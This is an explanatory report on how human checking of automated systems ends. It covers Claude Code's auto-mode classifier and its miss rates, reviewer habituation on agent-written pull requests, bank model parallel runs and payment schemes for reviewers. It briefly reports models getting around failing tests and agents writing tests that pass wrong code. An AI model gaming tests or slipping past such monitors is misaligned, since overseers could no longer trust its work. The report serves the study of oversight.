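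Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Repeated prompts also can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers who saw the command early missed it.

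The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. Their job was much easier because the simulated day was short, the prompts used plain language and seven of the 18 actions overstepped. Neither experiment measured how well developers protect their own code during a working day.

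Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's site, says Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The evidence would be much better if an outside team repeated the experiment with developers working on their own projects.

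### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

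Every session in the comparison had already been flagged, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the manual check works better. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random for similar tasks.

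### How the automated check works

Auto mode gives a second AI model the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. The model checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the project, and whether the user authorized it. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

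The check first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then examines the flagged actions more carefully. In Anthropic's March tests, this second step cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% came from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

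### Which came first, the test or the end of checking?

Many users had stopped checking permission prompts long before anyone tested a replacement. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and the February study found that automatic approval was already widespread. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released auto mode, the replacement, as a preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July.

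Anthropic made auto mode the default only after the larger tests. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. timwei reports that Anthropic extended this default to all plans on 25 September. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The company was already confident in the check before it published the August results. The developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

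The change almost certainly added protection for people who had switched off the prompts or were approving everything. It is harder to justify for careful reviewers, and Anthropic itself wrote in March that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression". The August tests don't resolve that concern, because they compared auto mode with typical users, and the testers caught very little. The announcement also gives no exit rule, such as a maximum miss rate that auto mode had to meet before it became the default.

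Permission prompts used to appear in about 80% of new users' sessions. Now new users get them only if they choose manual approval, which careful users can still do.

### What the 11% miss rate leaves to the user

Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. Dangerous commands are probably rare, so the ones it misses would be a much smaller share of all commands. Suppose an office's agents run 100,000 commands a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Auto mode would let through about 11 of the 100 dangerous commands, or 17 at the 17% miss rate from the March tests. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers would let through 86.

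Reading all 100,000 commands at eight seconds each would take about 220 hours. If 2,000 of them affected live systems, reading only those would take about four and a half hours. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Choose a permission mode* suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who also stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

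Users can also help by saying exactly what they authorize. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For instance, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the shared history.

Other protections work without anyone having to judge a command. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and a backup the agent can't touch makes a deletion reversible. Auto mode does not check whether the finished code is any good, so the user still has to decide that.

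## Human review of code written by AI

Most software teams decide whether a coding agent's code is good enough to keep separately from approving the agent's commands. They do so in a pull request, a change that a developer or agent proposes to a shared project. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report from GitHub, which hosts many such projects, that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

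A pull request shows which lines the author wants to add or delete, usually with a description and the results of automated tests. A reviewer works out what the change would do, comments on particular lines, and then approves it, requests changes or leaves the comments without a verdict. Someone then merges the accepted change into the shared code. Reviewers also learn how the project works, which they need to know when something breaks later.

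### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that people become less careful as they review more agent-written code. They studied 11,429 reviews that 400 people wrote over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. The team ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

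| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the reviews that didn't approve the code were comments without a verdict, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. Comments per review fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

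The team tried to rule out several other causes. The median pull request size stayed flat, so later changes were not obviously easier to review. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did. This check is weaker because experience grows with time, and the two are hard to separate when a typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.

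Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rose by about nine points each for Copilot, Codex and Devin, so an improvement in just one agent wouldn't explain the increase. Among all repeat reviewers, though, only the rise for Copilot was clearly more than chance.

None of these checks rules out that agents in general got better. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during 2025. Better agents would raise approval of agent-written code and leave approval of human-written code unchanged, which is the pattern they found. They favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers also commented less, and they argue that someone who trusted the agent for good reasons would keep inspecting its code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line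 of a good change may have nothing to say about it.

The fall in requested changes is just as ambiguous, because the figure would halve if agents made half as many serious mistakes or if reviewers noticed half as many of them. To tell which happened, someone would have to plant known faults, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, or trace which approved changes later caused failures.

### Changes with no recorded review

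In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same dataset. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that had one, 59% were reviewed only by other AI agents, 10% only by people and 31% by both. (The paper's text gives 40% for the last group, but its count of 4,034 works out at 31%.) People visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

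Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the other 84% may include changes that maintainers, the people who run a project, read and merged without writing anything.

In projects where the data included both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. This also makes the 16% look less like a response to AI. Many of these projects apparently leave little trace of human review, regardless of who wrote the code. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

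Some projects seem to accept agents' work almost automatically. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied code changes by agents that were meant to make software run faster. Projects that had accepted more than 91% of earlier agent pull requests merged 96% of the fixes by OpenAI's Codex, and 97% of those merged fixes had no third-party review. A good track record can justify lighter checking, but if nobody independently reviewed the earlier changes either, the record shows only that the project accepted them.

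### Evidence that review has become more common

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, close to the steady 14% for human-written ones.

Agarwal and colleagues say this runs opposite to the habituation result. Both findings can be true, though, because a project could review more of its agents' changes while giving each one less attention. The periods also differ, since the habituation data end in July 2025, before much of the rise in review.

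Projects that still skipped some reviews did so selectively, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This resembles sampling changes for review according to risk, although a bad test can let later bugs through.

The reviews were often not very independent. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person involved was the developer who had assigned the work to the agent, whereas 21.5% of human-written ones involved only their author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this developer counts as a separate reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool. The second view seems more accurate when the instructions are at fault, because the person who wrote an unclear request may not notice that the agent misunderstood it.

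*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) provides weaker evidence of stricter review. It found that projects merged a falling share of agents' pull requests in several categories of work. Reviewers may have become more conservative, but the agents' changes may also have become harder to integrate.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* has more recent figures, from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects. Up to June 2026, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, it fell below 30%.

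Reviewers in those projects also wrote less than half as many comments per 1,000 lines as in early 2024, but they may have written just as many comments in total. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and spreading the same number of comments over that much more code would cut the rate by about 65%.

### Longer waits for a reviewer

A review queue can grow quickly even when reviewers are only slightly short of time. If a team can review 40 pull requests a week and its developers and agents submit 50, after ten weeks 100 are waiting and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. The team then has to find more reviewers, submit less or merge some changes unread.

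*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work. The median pull request spent 5.4 times as long in review when organizations were using AI most as when they were using it least. The number merged without any review rose by 31.3%, so a team that had been merging ten unreviewed pull requests a week would now merge about 13.

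The open-source studies also found longer waits. In the habituation study, the median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's earlier work to 13.5 hours later. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge for merged agent-written changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026. Human-written changes slowed from about five hours to eight.

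These times include waiting, so they measure how long review delays a change, not how much staff time it takes. A change may sit for a day before someone reads it for five minutes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites one sign that the work itself has grown. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

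### What developers report about their own checking

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Some had become less careful. One recalled using the tools six months earlier "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Others described a growing burden, including one who now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

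Between the two surveys, 40% of the engineers shifted their ratings towards spending more time on code review and 23% towards spending less. The average change was small enough to be chance, but an average can hide a team in which one person has stopped checking and another is checking more to compensate. When several tasks were taken together, the engineers' effort did shift significantly from creating software to verifying it. The tools have changed greatly since April 2025, so these patterns may be different now.

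Developers generally say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

Developers may not take the extra care they report when reviewing AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a change labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. By June 2025, the reviewers in the habituation study were also approving agent-written code more readily than human-written code. Both results are reasons not to treat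 a stated policy of extra care as evidence that people follow it, though neither shows that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves.

### Companies that removed or restored human review

Zed, which makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for its tool Delta. Developers write, review and merge changes within their conversations with coding agents. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta's code by 16 September 2026. They may well read the code, but there are no pull requests to record whether they did.

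Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, has published a series of steps in AI adoption and placed the company on the third, "pushing toward 4". According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, automatic reviews check the code on the third step and people deal only with exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These accounts of working practice come from individual employees and don't establish that either company has formally abolished human review. Both companies publish measurements of how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

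Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a December 2025 interruption to one of its cloud services that involved its AI coding tool, Kiro. The company described the underlying problem as misconfigured access controls, which could occur with any developer tool.

Amazon's response to a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026 is disputed. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC as reporting that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

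Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems at Amazon, under which engineers need two reviews before releasing a change. If that rule covers every change to those systems, it is consistent with Amazon denying that it has a special rule for AI. Amazon would then have tightened human review after failures without accepting that AI-written code had caused them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that AI code nobody had read brought down the site, but reasonable evidence that a company heavily committed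 to AI still turned to human reviewers when its systems became unreliable.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of AI policies in open-source projects. The study found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

A rule that a human must approve code written by AI depends on an accurate record of who gave the approval, since an agent may be working through a developer's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines this problem at a financial technology startup that began enforcing conditions for merging in autumn 2026. The startup merged about 46 pull requests a week before the change and 127 a week afterwards. The earlier period included setting up the project, so the conditions probably didn't cause the increase, but they didn't prevent fast merging.

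### What automated checks replace, and what they miss

Teams that read less code rely more on automated tests, which run the software with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test might confirm that a 10% discount on a $50 order gives a price of $45. The tests won't show what happens when a customer enters two discount codes unless someone thought to test that. Other programs scan for known security flaws or code that breaks the project's style rules.

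Tests are a weaker check when the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests. If it misunderstands how discounts should combine, it can write code that calculates the wrong price and a test that expects that price, so the test will pass. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also cites research in which models got around failing tests. The practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* seem aware of this, as they were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes.

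Many projects now also use AI reviewers. Qodo, which sells one, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined the claim that such tools can work without people. Among agent-written pull requests with comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45% of those with comments only from AI reviewers and 68% of those with comments only from people. In 59 of the 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after AI-only review, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem.

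This comparison doesn't show that AI reviewers cause good changes to fail. A project may ignore a change it never wanted, leaving only automatic comments on it. Merging is also a poor measure of quality, and the newest AI reviewers are probably much better than those in the study. A more lasting concern, which Chowdhury and colleagues also mention, is that AI reviewers often check code written by agents from the same company. They may then miss the mistakes the agent was most likely to make, just as two similar programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

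The team would not learn how its software works from automated checks, even perfect ones. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The paper proposes that independent auditors select a piece of work and ask the staff responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. The proposal doesn't require anyone to read every line.

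## Banks that run old and new models side by side

Software companies mostly decide for themselves when people can stop reading an agent's code. But when large US banks began using their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed, they had to run the new calculation beside the old one until a government supervisor let them stop. Although the rules allowed a bank to finish in a year, the first banks to finish probably took about four.

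### What the capital models calculate

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones. Under the old US rules, most home mortgages counted at half their value. With a minimum of 8%, a bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of such mortgages, however reliable the borrowers were.

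Basel II, an international agreement, let banks estimate the risks themselves. For each group of loans, a bank's models predict how many borrowers will default and how much the bank will lose when they do, and a formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. If the weight on those mortgages falls to 20%, the bank needs only $1.6 million in capital. Banks also had to model operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures.

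Eubanks (2008), in *Basel II in the United States*, expected the new method to be compulsory for 11 of the largest US banks. Other banks could opt in. Lower capital requirements were a large part of the attraction, because they let a bank lend more with the same shareholders' money. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reported that a trial calculation had shown large reductions in required capital, and that regulators had responded by proposing limits on how fast the requirement could fall.

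### A supervisor controls the exit

Four US regulators, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), explained the procedure in their 2008 *Interagency Statement*. A bank began with a plan that its board had approved. During the parallel run, the old rules still determined its capital, and each quarter it sent its supervisor a confidential report with the new figures.

To finish the run, the bank had to meet the requirements for at least four consecutive quarters "to the satisfaction of its primary Federal supervisor". The supervisor could reject a quarter and extend the run. The requirements covered the bank's data, systems and controls, but the statement set no maximum gap between predicted and actual losses. The bank also had to validate its own models, and the supervisor's examinations did not count as validation.

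Even then, banks moved to the models gradually. The table shows the original timetable for an imaginary bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets under the old rules and $700 billion under its models.

| Stage | Minimum length | Lowest risk-weighted assets allowed | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | 4 quarters | $1,000 billion | $80 billion |
| First floor, 95% | 4 quarters | $950 billion | $76 billion |
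| Second floor, 90% | 4 quarters | $900 billion | $72 billion |
| Third floor, 85% | 4 quarters | $850 billion | $68 billion |
| Models alone | No limit | $700 billion | $56 billion |

The bank needed its supervisor's approval at every step, so the full reduction in capital would take at least four years. A serious error in the models would also do less damage in the early stages, because the floor limited how much the bank could cut its capital.

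### How one year became four or more

The rule took effect on 1 April 2008. Banks it already covered had to plan to reach the first floor by April 2011, which meant starting their parallel runs by April 2010. The US Federal Reserve reported that some institutions had begun the transition by the end of 2009.

Regulators first allowed banks to stop running both models on 21 February 2014. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014) lists eight groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, that would use the new method from the second quarter of that year. A bank that had started in April 2010 would have completed 16 quarters by the time it switched, four times the minimum. Some of the eight may have started later, because firms that came under the rule after 2008 had a later deadline.

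Wells Fargo got permission to end its parallel run from the second quarter of 2015, according to the Federal Reserve (2015). Bank of America got approval that September, effective in the fourth quarter, according to A&O Shearman's *US Banking Agencies Approve Bank of America to Begin Using Advanced Approaches* (2015). If both runs began in April 2010, they lasted 20 and 22 quarters.

Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so the reasons for the delay are partly guesswork. The financial crisis had exposed weak risk management, and supervisors spent 2009 trying to correct it. Operational risk was another obstacle. *Still no end in sight for US banks' parallel run*, an article on Risk.net, describes banks that were certain about the next set of capital rules but had no clear answer on whether their operational-risk models complied.

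A change in the law also removed much of the reward for finishing a parallel run. In June 2011, regulators adopted a rule requiring the largest banks to calculate their capital requirements both ways and meet the stricter result (RPC's *Reg Spotlight*, 2011). The FDIC noted during that rulemaking that no US bank had yet reached even the first of the original floors. Under the new rule, the imaginary bank would need $80 billion with or without its models. If the models gave a figure above $1 trillion, leaving the parallel run would raise its requirement. A bank in that position has little reason to hurry, so the length of these runs is poor evidence of how long it took to establish that the models worked.

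### What the parallel run cost

No published figure separates the cost of the parallel run from the rest of Basel II. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2006), which supervises national banks, used a survey in which 19 organizations expected to spend an average of $42 million each on the whole project over several years. Ten of them said they would have spent part of that money anyway to improve their risk management, 45% on average. Seven estimated their continuing costs, which averaged $2.4 million a year. At that rate, three extra years of running both systems would cost about $7 million.

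The reports themselves were a small part of this. The Federal Reserve's estimate, which appears to cover the quarterly forms, is 52,500 hours a year for 21 institutions, or 2,500 hours each. At $50 an hour, that is $125,000 a year per institution.

Under the original rules, waiting could cost far more than the paperwork. Each year's delay in reaching the first floor would make the imaginary bank hold up to $4 billion more capital. If shareholders' money costs five percentage points more than borrowed money, that extra capital costs up to $200 million a year. The actual cost could be much lower, because banks usually hold more capital than the minimum and might not have reduced their capital when the rules allowed it. After the 2011 rule, banks had no such saving to lose by waiting.

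### Can four quarters test a model of rare losses?

The credit-risk formulas are meant to give a bank enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in a thousand. A single year without losses exceeding that capital is almost no evidence that they do, because at 95% confidence it rules out only a yearly chance of such losses above 95%. Ten banks running for five years each would lower that bound to about 6% if their losses were independent, but a financial crisis hits them all at once.

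A year is long enough to test the more ordinary predictions. If a model predicts that 1% of 100,000 mortgages will default and 1.5% do, the 500 extra defaults are far too many to be chance, provided borrowers default independently. A parallel run also shows whether data arrive on time and whether the bank can produce the same figures twice. But a model that badly underestimates defaults in a recession can look accurate in a calm year, and the years from 2010 to 2014 were mostly a recovery.

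The FDIC's statement describes the parallel run's modest purpose as showing that systems and processes are working and need only minor changes. The evidence about severe losses had to come from older data and from judgement about whether the model made sense.

Supervisors sometimes overrode the models too. Citigroup disclosed that, as a condition of leaving the parallel run, it had to increase its operational-risk assets from $232 billion to $288 billion, which at 8% requires about $4.5 billion more capital. The supervisor therefore approved the bank's exit without accepting its model's figure. The stated reason was the operating environment for the whole banking industry, rather than an error in Citigroup's calculation. The increase was a sensible way to allow for losses that four good quarters couldn't rule out.

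The parallel runs also exposed problems in the capital rule, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC later proposed corrections, largely because of what they had seen while reviewing the runs. Outsiders could learn much less, because the banks' quarterly reports stayed confidential during the run. GAO had recommended annual public reports comparing results under the old and new rules.

In July 2023 the three agencies proposed to end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk, partly because the models could produce different capital requirements for banks with similar risks. A parallel run at one bank could not have revealed this inconsistency, because finding it requires comparing several banks. The Federal Reserve's *Advanced Approaches Capital Framework Implementation* sets out the same four-quarter minimum for parallel runs at any bank that becomes subject to the existing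 framework.

### Old rules and new models in money-laundering detection

Banks also run old and new systems together when they use machine learning to detect money laundering. The old system is usually a set of fixed rules. A rule might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which US banks must report a cash transaction. Each flag produces an alert, and an investigator decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. Most alerts are false positives, meaning the investigator finds an innocent explanation.

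A machine-learning model combines many signals, such as a customer's usual spending and links to other accounts, into a risk score. It can ignore a shopkeeper's regular deposits and flag an unusual chain of transfers that breaks no fixed rule. But the bank has a legal duty to report suspicious activity, and if it switches off the old rules too soon, it may miss cases that only those rules would have caught.

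HSBC is the best-known example. In 2023 Google Cloud, which supplies the bank's new system, announced that the system had found two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with more than 60% fewer alerts. These impressive figures come from the company selling the product. They don't show how long the old and new systems ran together, or how many cases only the old rules caught, which a bank needs to know before it can safely switch those rules off.

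Suppose a bank's rules produce 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 are worth reporting. A new model produces 4,000 alerts, of which 1,000 are worth reporting, an improvement within the range claimed for HSBC. An investigator needs half an hour for each alert.

| Which system raised the alert | Alerts | Worth reporting | Investigators' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,000 | 350 | 1,000 hours |
| Old rules only | 8,000 | 50 | 4,000 hours |
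| New model only | 2,000 | 650 | 1,000 hours |

During the overlap, the bank needs 6,000 hours of investigators' time a month, compared with 5,000 before. Switching off the rules cuts this to 2,000 but loses 50 reports. Finding each of those reports therefore takes 80 hours, or $4,000 at $50 an hour. Whether that is too much depends on what the reports contain, because exposing a terrorist's bank account would justify more spending than finding 50 cases of minor tax evasion.

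The bank could also investigate a random tenth of the alerts that only the old rules raise. That would take 400 hours and find about five reportable cases a month. A rise to 15 would strongly suggest that the new model was getting worse or that criminals had changed their methods. The bank would also need to sample customers whom neither system flagged, since both can miss the same cases.

Even an investigator's decision is an uncertain standard. Banks rarely learn whether a report led to a conviction, so "worth reporting" means only that someone at the bank found the activity suspicious. If investigators know which system raised an alert, they may also examine the new model's alerts more closely or dismiss them more quickly.

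### When the new system finds the old one's mistakes

In the example, the new model finds 650 cases a month that the bank had been missing. The bank may then have to explain why it didn't report similar cases earlier. A bank that fears a penalty therefore has a reason to keep a pilot small or not run one at all.

In a December 2018 joint statement on innovation in anti-money-laundering controls, US regulators said that a pilot which exposed gaps in a bank's existing programme would not necessarily lead to supervisory action. They also said they would not automatically assume that existing processes were deficient just because an AI system had found something those processes missed.

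The bank still faces some risk, because the wording is only "not necessarily" and "not automatically". But the statement reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, and a bank that finds a serious gap and leaves it open has no promise of being excused.

### Supervisors' guidance before and after launch

For 15 years, the main US guidance on checking banks' models was a 2011 document known as SR 11-7. It recommended a form of parallel running in which a bank that adjusted a model would test the forecasts of both the old and new versions against what happened. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one.

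The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. It suggests comparison with other models as one way to assess a design, but its section on comparing a model's output with real outcomes doesn't mention testing two versions side by side. The table shows what the guidance describes as sound practice.

| Stage | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Before first use | Tests the model, examines its assumptions and data, and generally completes validation |
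| If the business need is urgent | May use the model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring |
| After launch | Compares predictions with outcomes and watches for changes in customers, products or markets |
| If performance deteriorates | Considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model |

The guidance sets no minimum period for these checks. How often a bank checks a model depends on how much the model matters and how quickly new data arrive. The guidance also says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 had no such threshold, as Management Solutions (2026) points out.

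On the same day, the agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on applying model-risk guidance to anti-money-laundering systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's list of withdrawn documents doesn't include the 2018 statement on pilots.

The new guidance excludes fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them, which probably includes many of the old money-laundering alert rules. It covers machine-learning models that replace those rules, but not generative AI or agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore face more detailed expectations for a conventional risk score than for an agent that reads the customer's file and recommends closing the alert.

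### Human review of generative AI in banks

The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers everyday systems as well as hypothetical ones.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" means full review. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and can intervene, much as experienced developers do with a coding agent. The choice between them may depend on how serious and reversible a mistake would be, how independently the system acts, and how many cases it handles.

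An AI system's technical sophistication matters less to its risk than what it is used for. A simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). The framework was prepared with AI, and the OCC says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework sensibly bases human review on consequences, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a bank needs before moving from approving each output to monitoring. It suggests that banks document, before launch and after any major change, which circumstances may require human review. It creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank can stop approving each output without first asking the OCC, whereas a bank in a Basel parallel run had to wait for written permission. Examiners can still question the decision afterwards.

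Regulators are also still finding out what banks do. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a topic in every routine examination. Examiners were asking how banks organized human review and whether they could shut a system down in an emergency, but had not mandated particular practices. Surveys of finance teams, such as Sage's, measure how many hours a week people spend validating AI output, but not how long a system's full review lasts. To learn that, examiners would have to record when each system's full review began, when it ended and what the bank knew about the system's error rate at the end.

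## Why organizations stop checking: incentives, competition and attention

Bank examiners could record when each human review ended and what the bank knew at the time, but they would still have to work out why it ended. A manager may withdraw a check, or it may continue officially after the people doing it have stopped looking closely. Researchers have offered four main explanations: careful checking is hard to reward, the losses from errors fall on someone else, checkers lose attention or skill, or the check is no longer worth its cost. More than one can apply in the same office, and they call for different remedies, since a bonus, for example, won't restore a lost skill.

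### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox". As an AI makes fewer mistakes, motivating people to look for them becomes more expensive. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone reads, so it has to pay for results, but careful reading rarely changes the result when the AI is nearly always right.

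Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $5 in time and effort and catches 80% of errors, while a reviewer who approves everything catches none. If the employer pays a bonus for each error caught, careful checking is worth the reviewer's while only if

error rate × 0.8 × bonus ≥ $5

The bonus therefore has to grow without limit as errors become rarer. If the employer instead pays for each correct output, the same calculation gives the reward needed, but the employer has to pay it almost every time, including when the AI was right without help.

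| AI error rate | Reward needed | Average pay per output, if the reward is for caught errors | Average pay per output, if the reward is for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 | $5 | $61 |
| 1% | $625 | $5 | $624 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | $5 | $6,249 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work avoids the problem. Under simple rules, such as a fixed sum per correct output, average pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a perfect month, the minimum they derive rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum grows a hundredfold under the simple rules and triples under the elaborate ones for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk.

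The proof doesn't cover a bonus for each caught error, which looks much cheaper in the table. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 400 outputs a week would earn the $6,250 bonus about once every three weeks. At 0.01%, the bonus would be $62,500, earned about once every seven months. Few people would accept an income that depends so heavily on luck. Reviewers would also be tempted to report correct outputs as errors, so someone would have to check their claims.

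Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus to reviewers who catch them. If the employer in the example plants errors in 2% of outputs and pays $312.50 for each one caught, careful checking is worth the reviewers' effort even if the AI never makes a mistake of its own. The average cost stays at $5 per output, because reviewers don't know which outputs contain a planted error and have to check them all.

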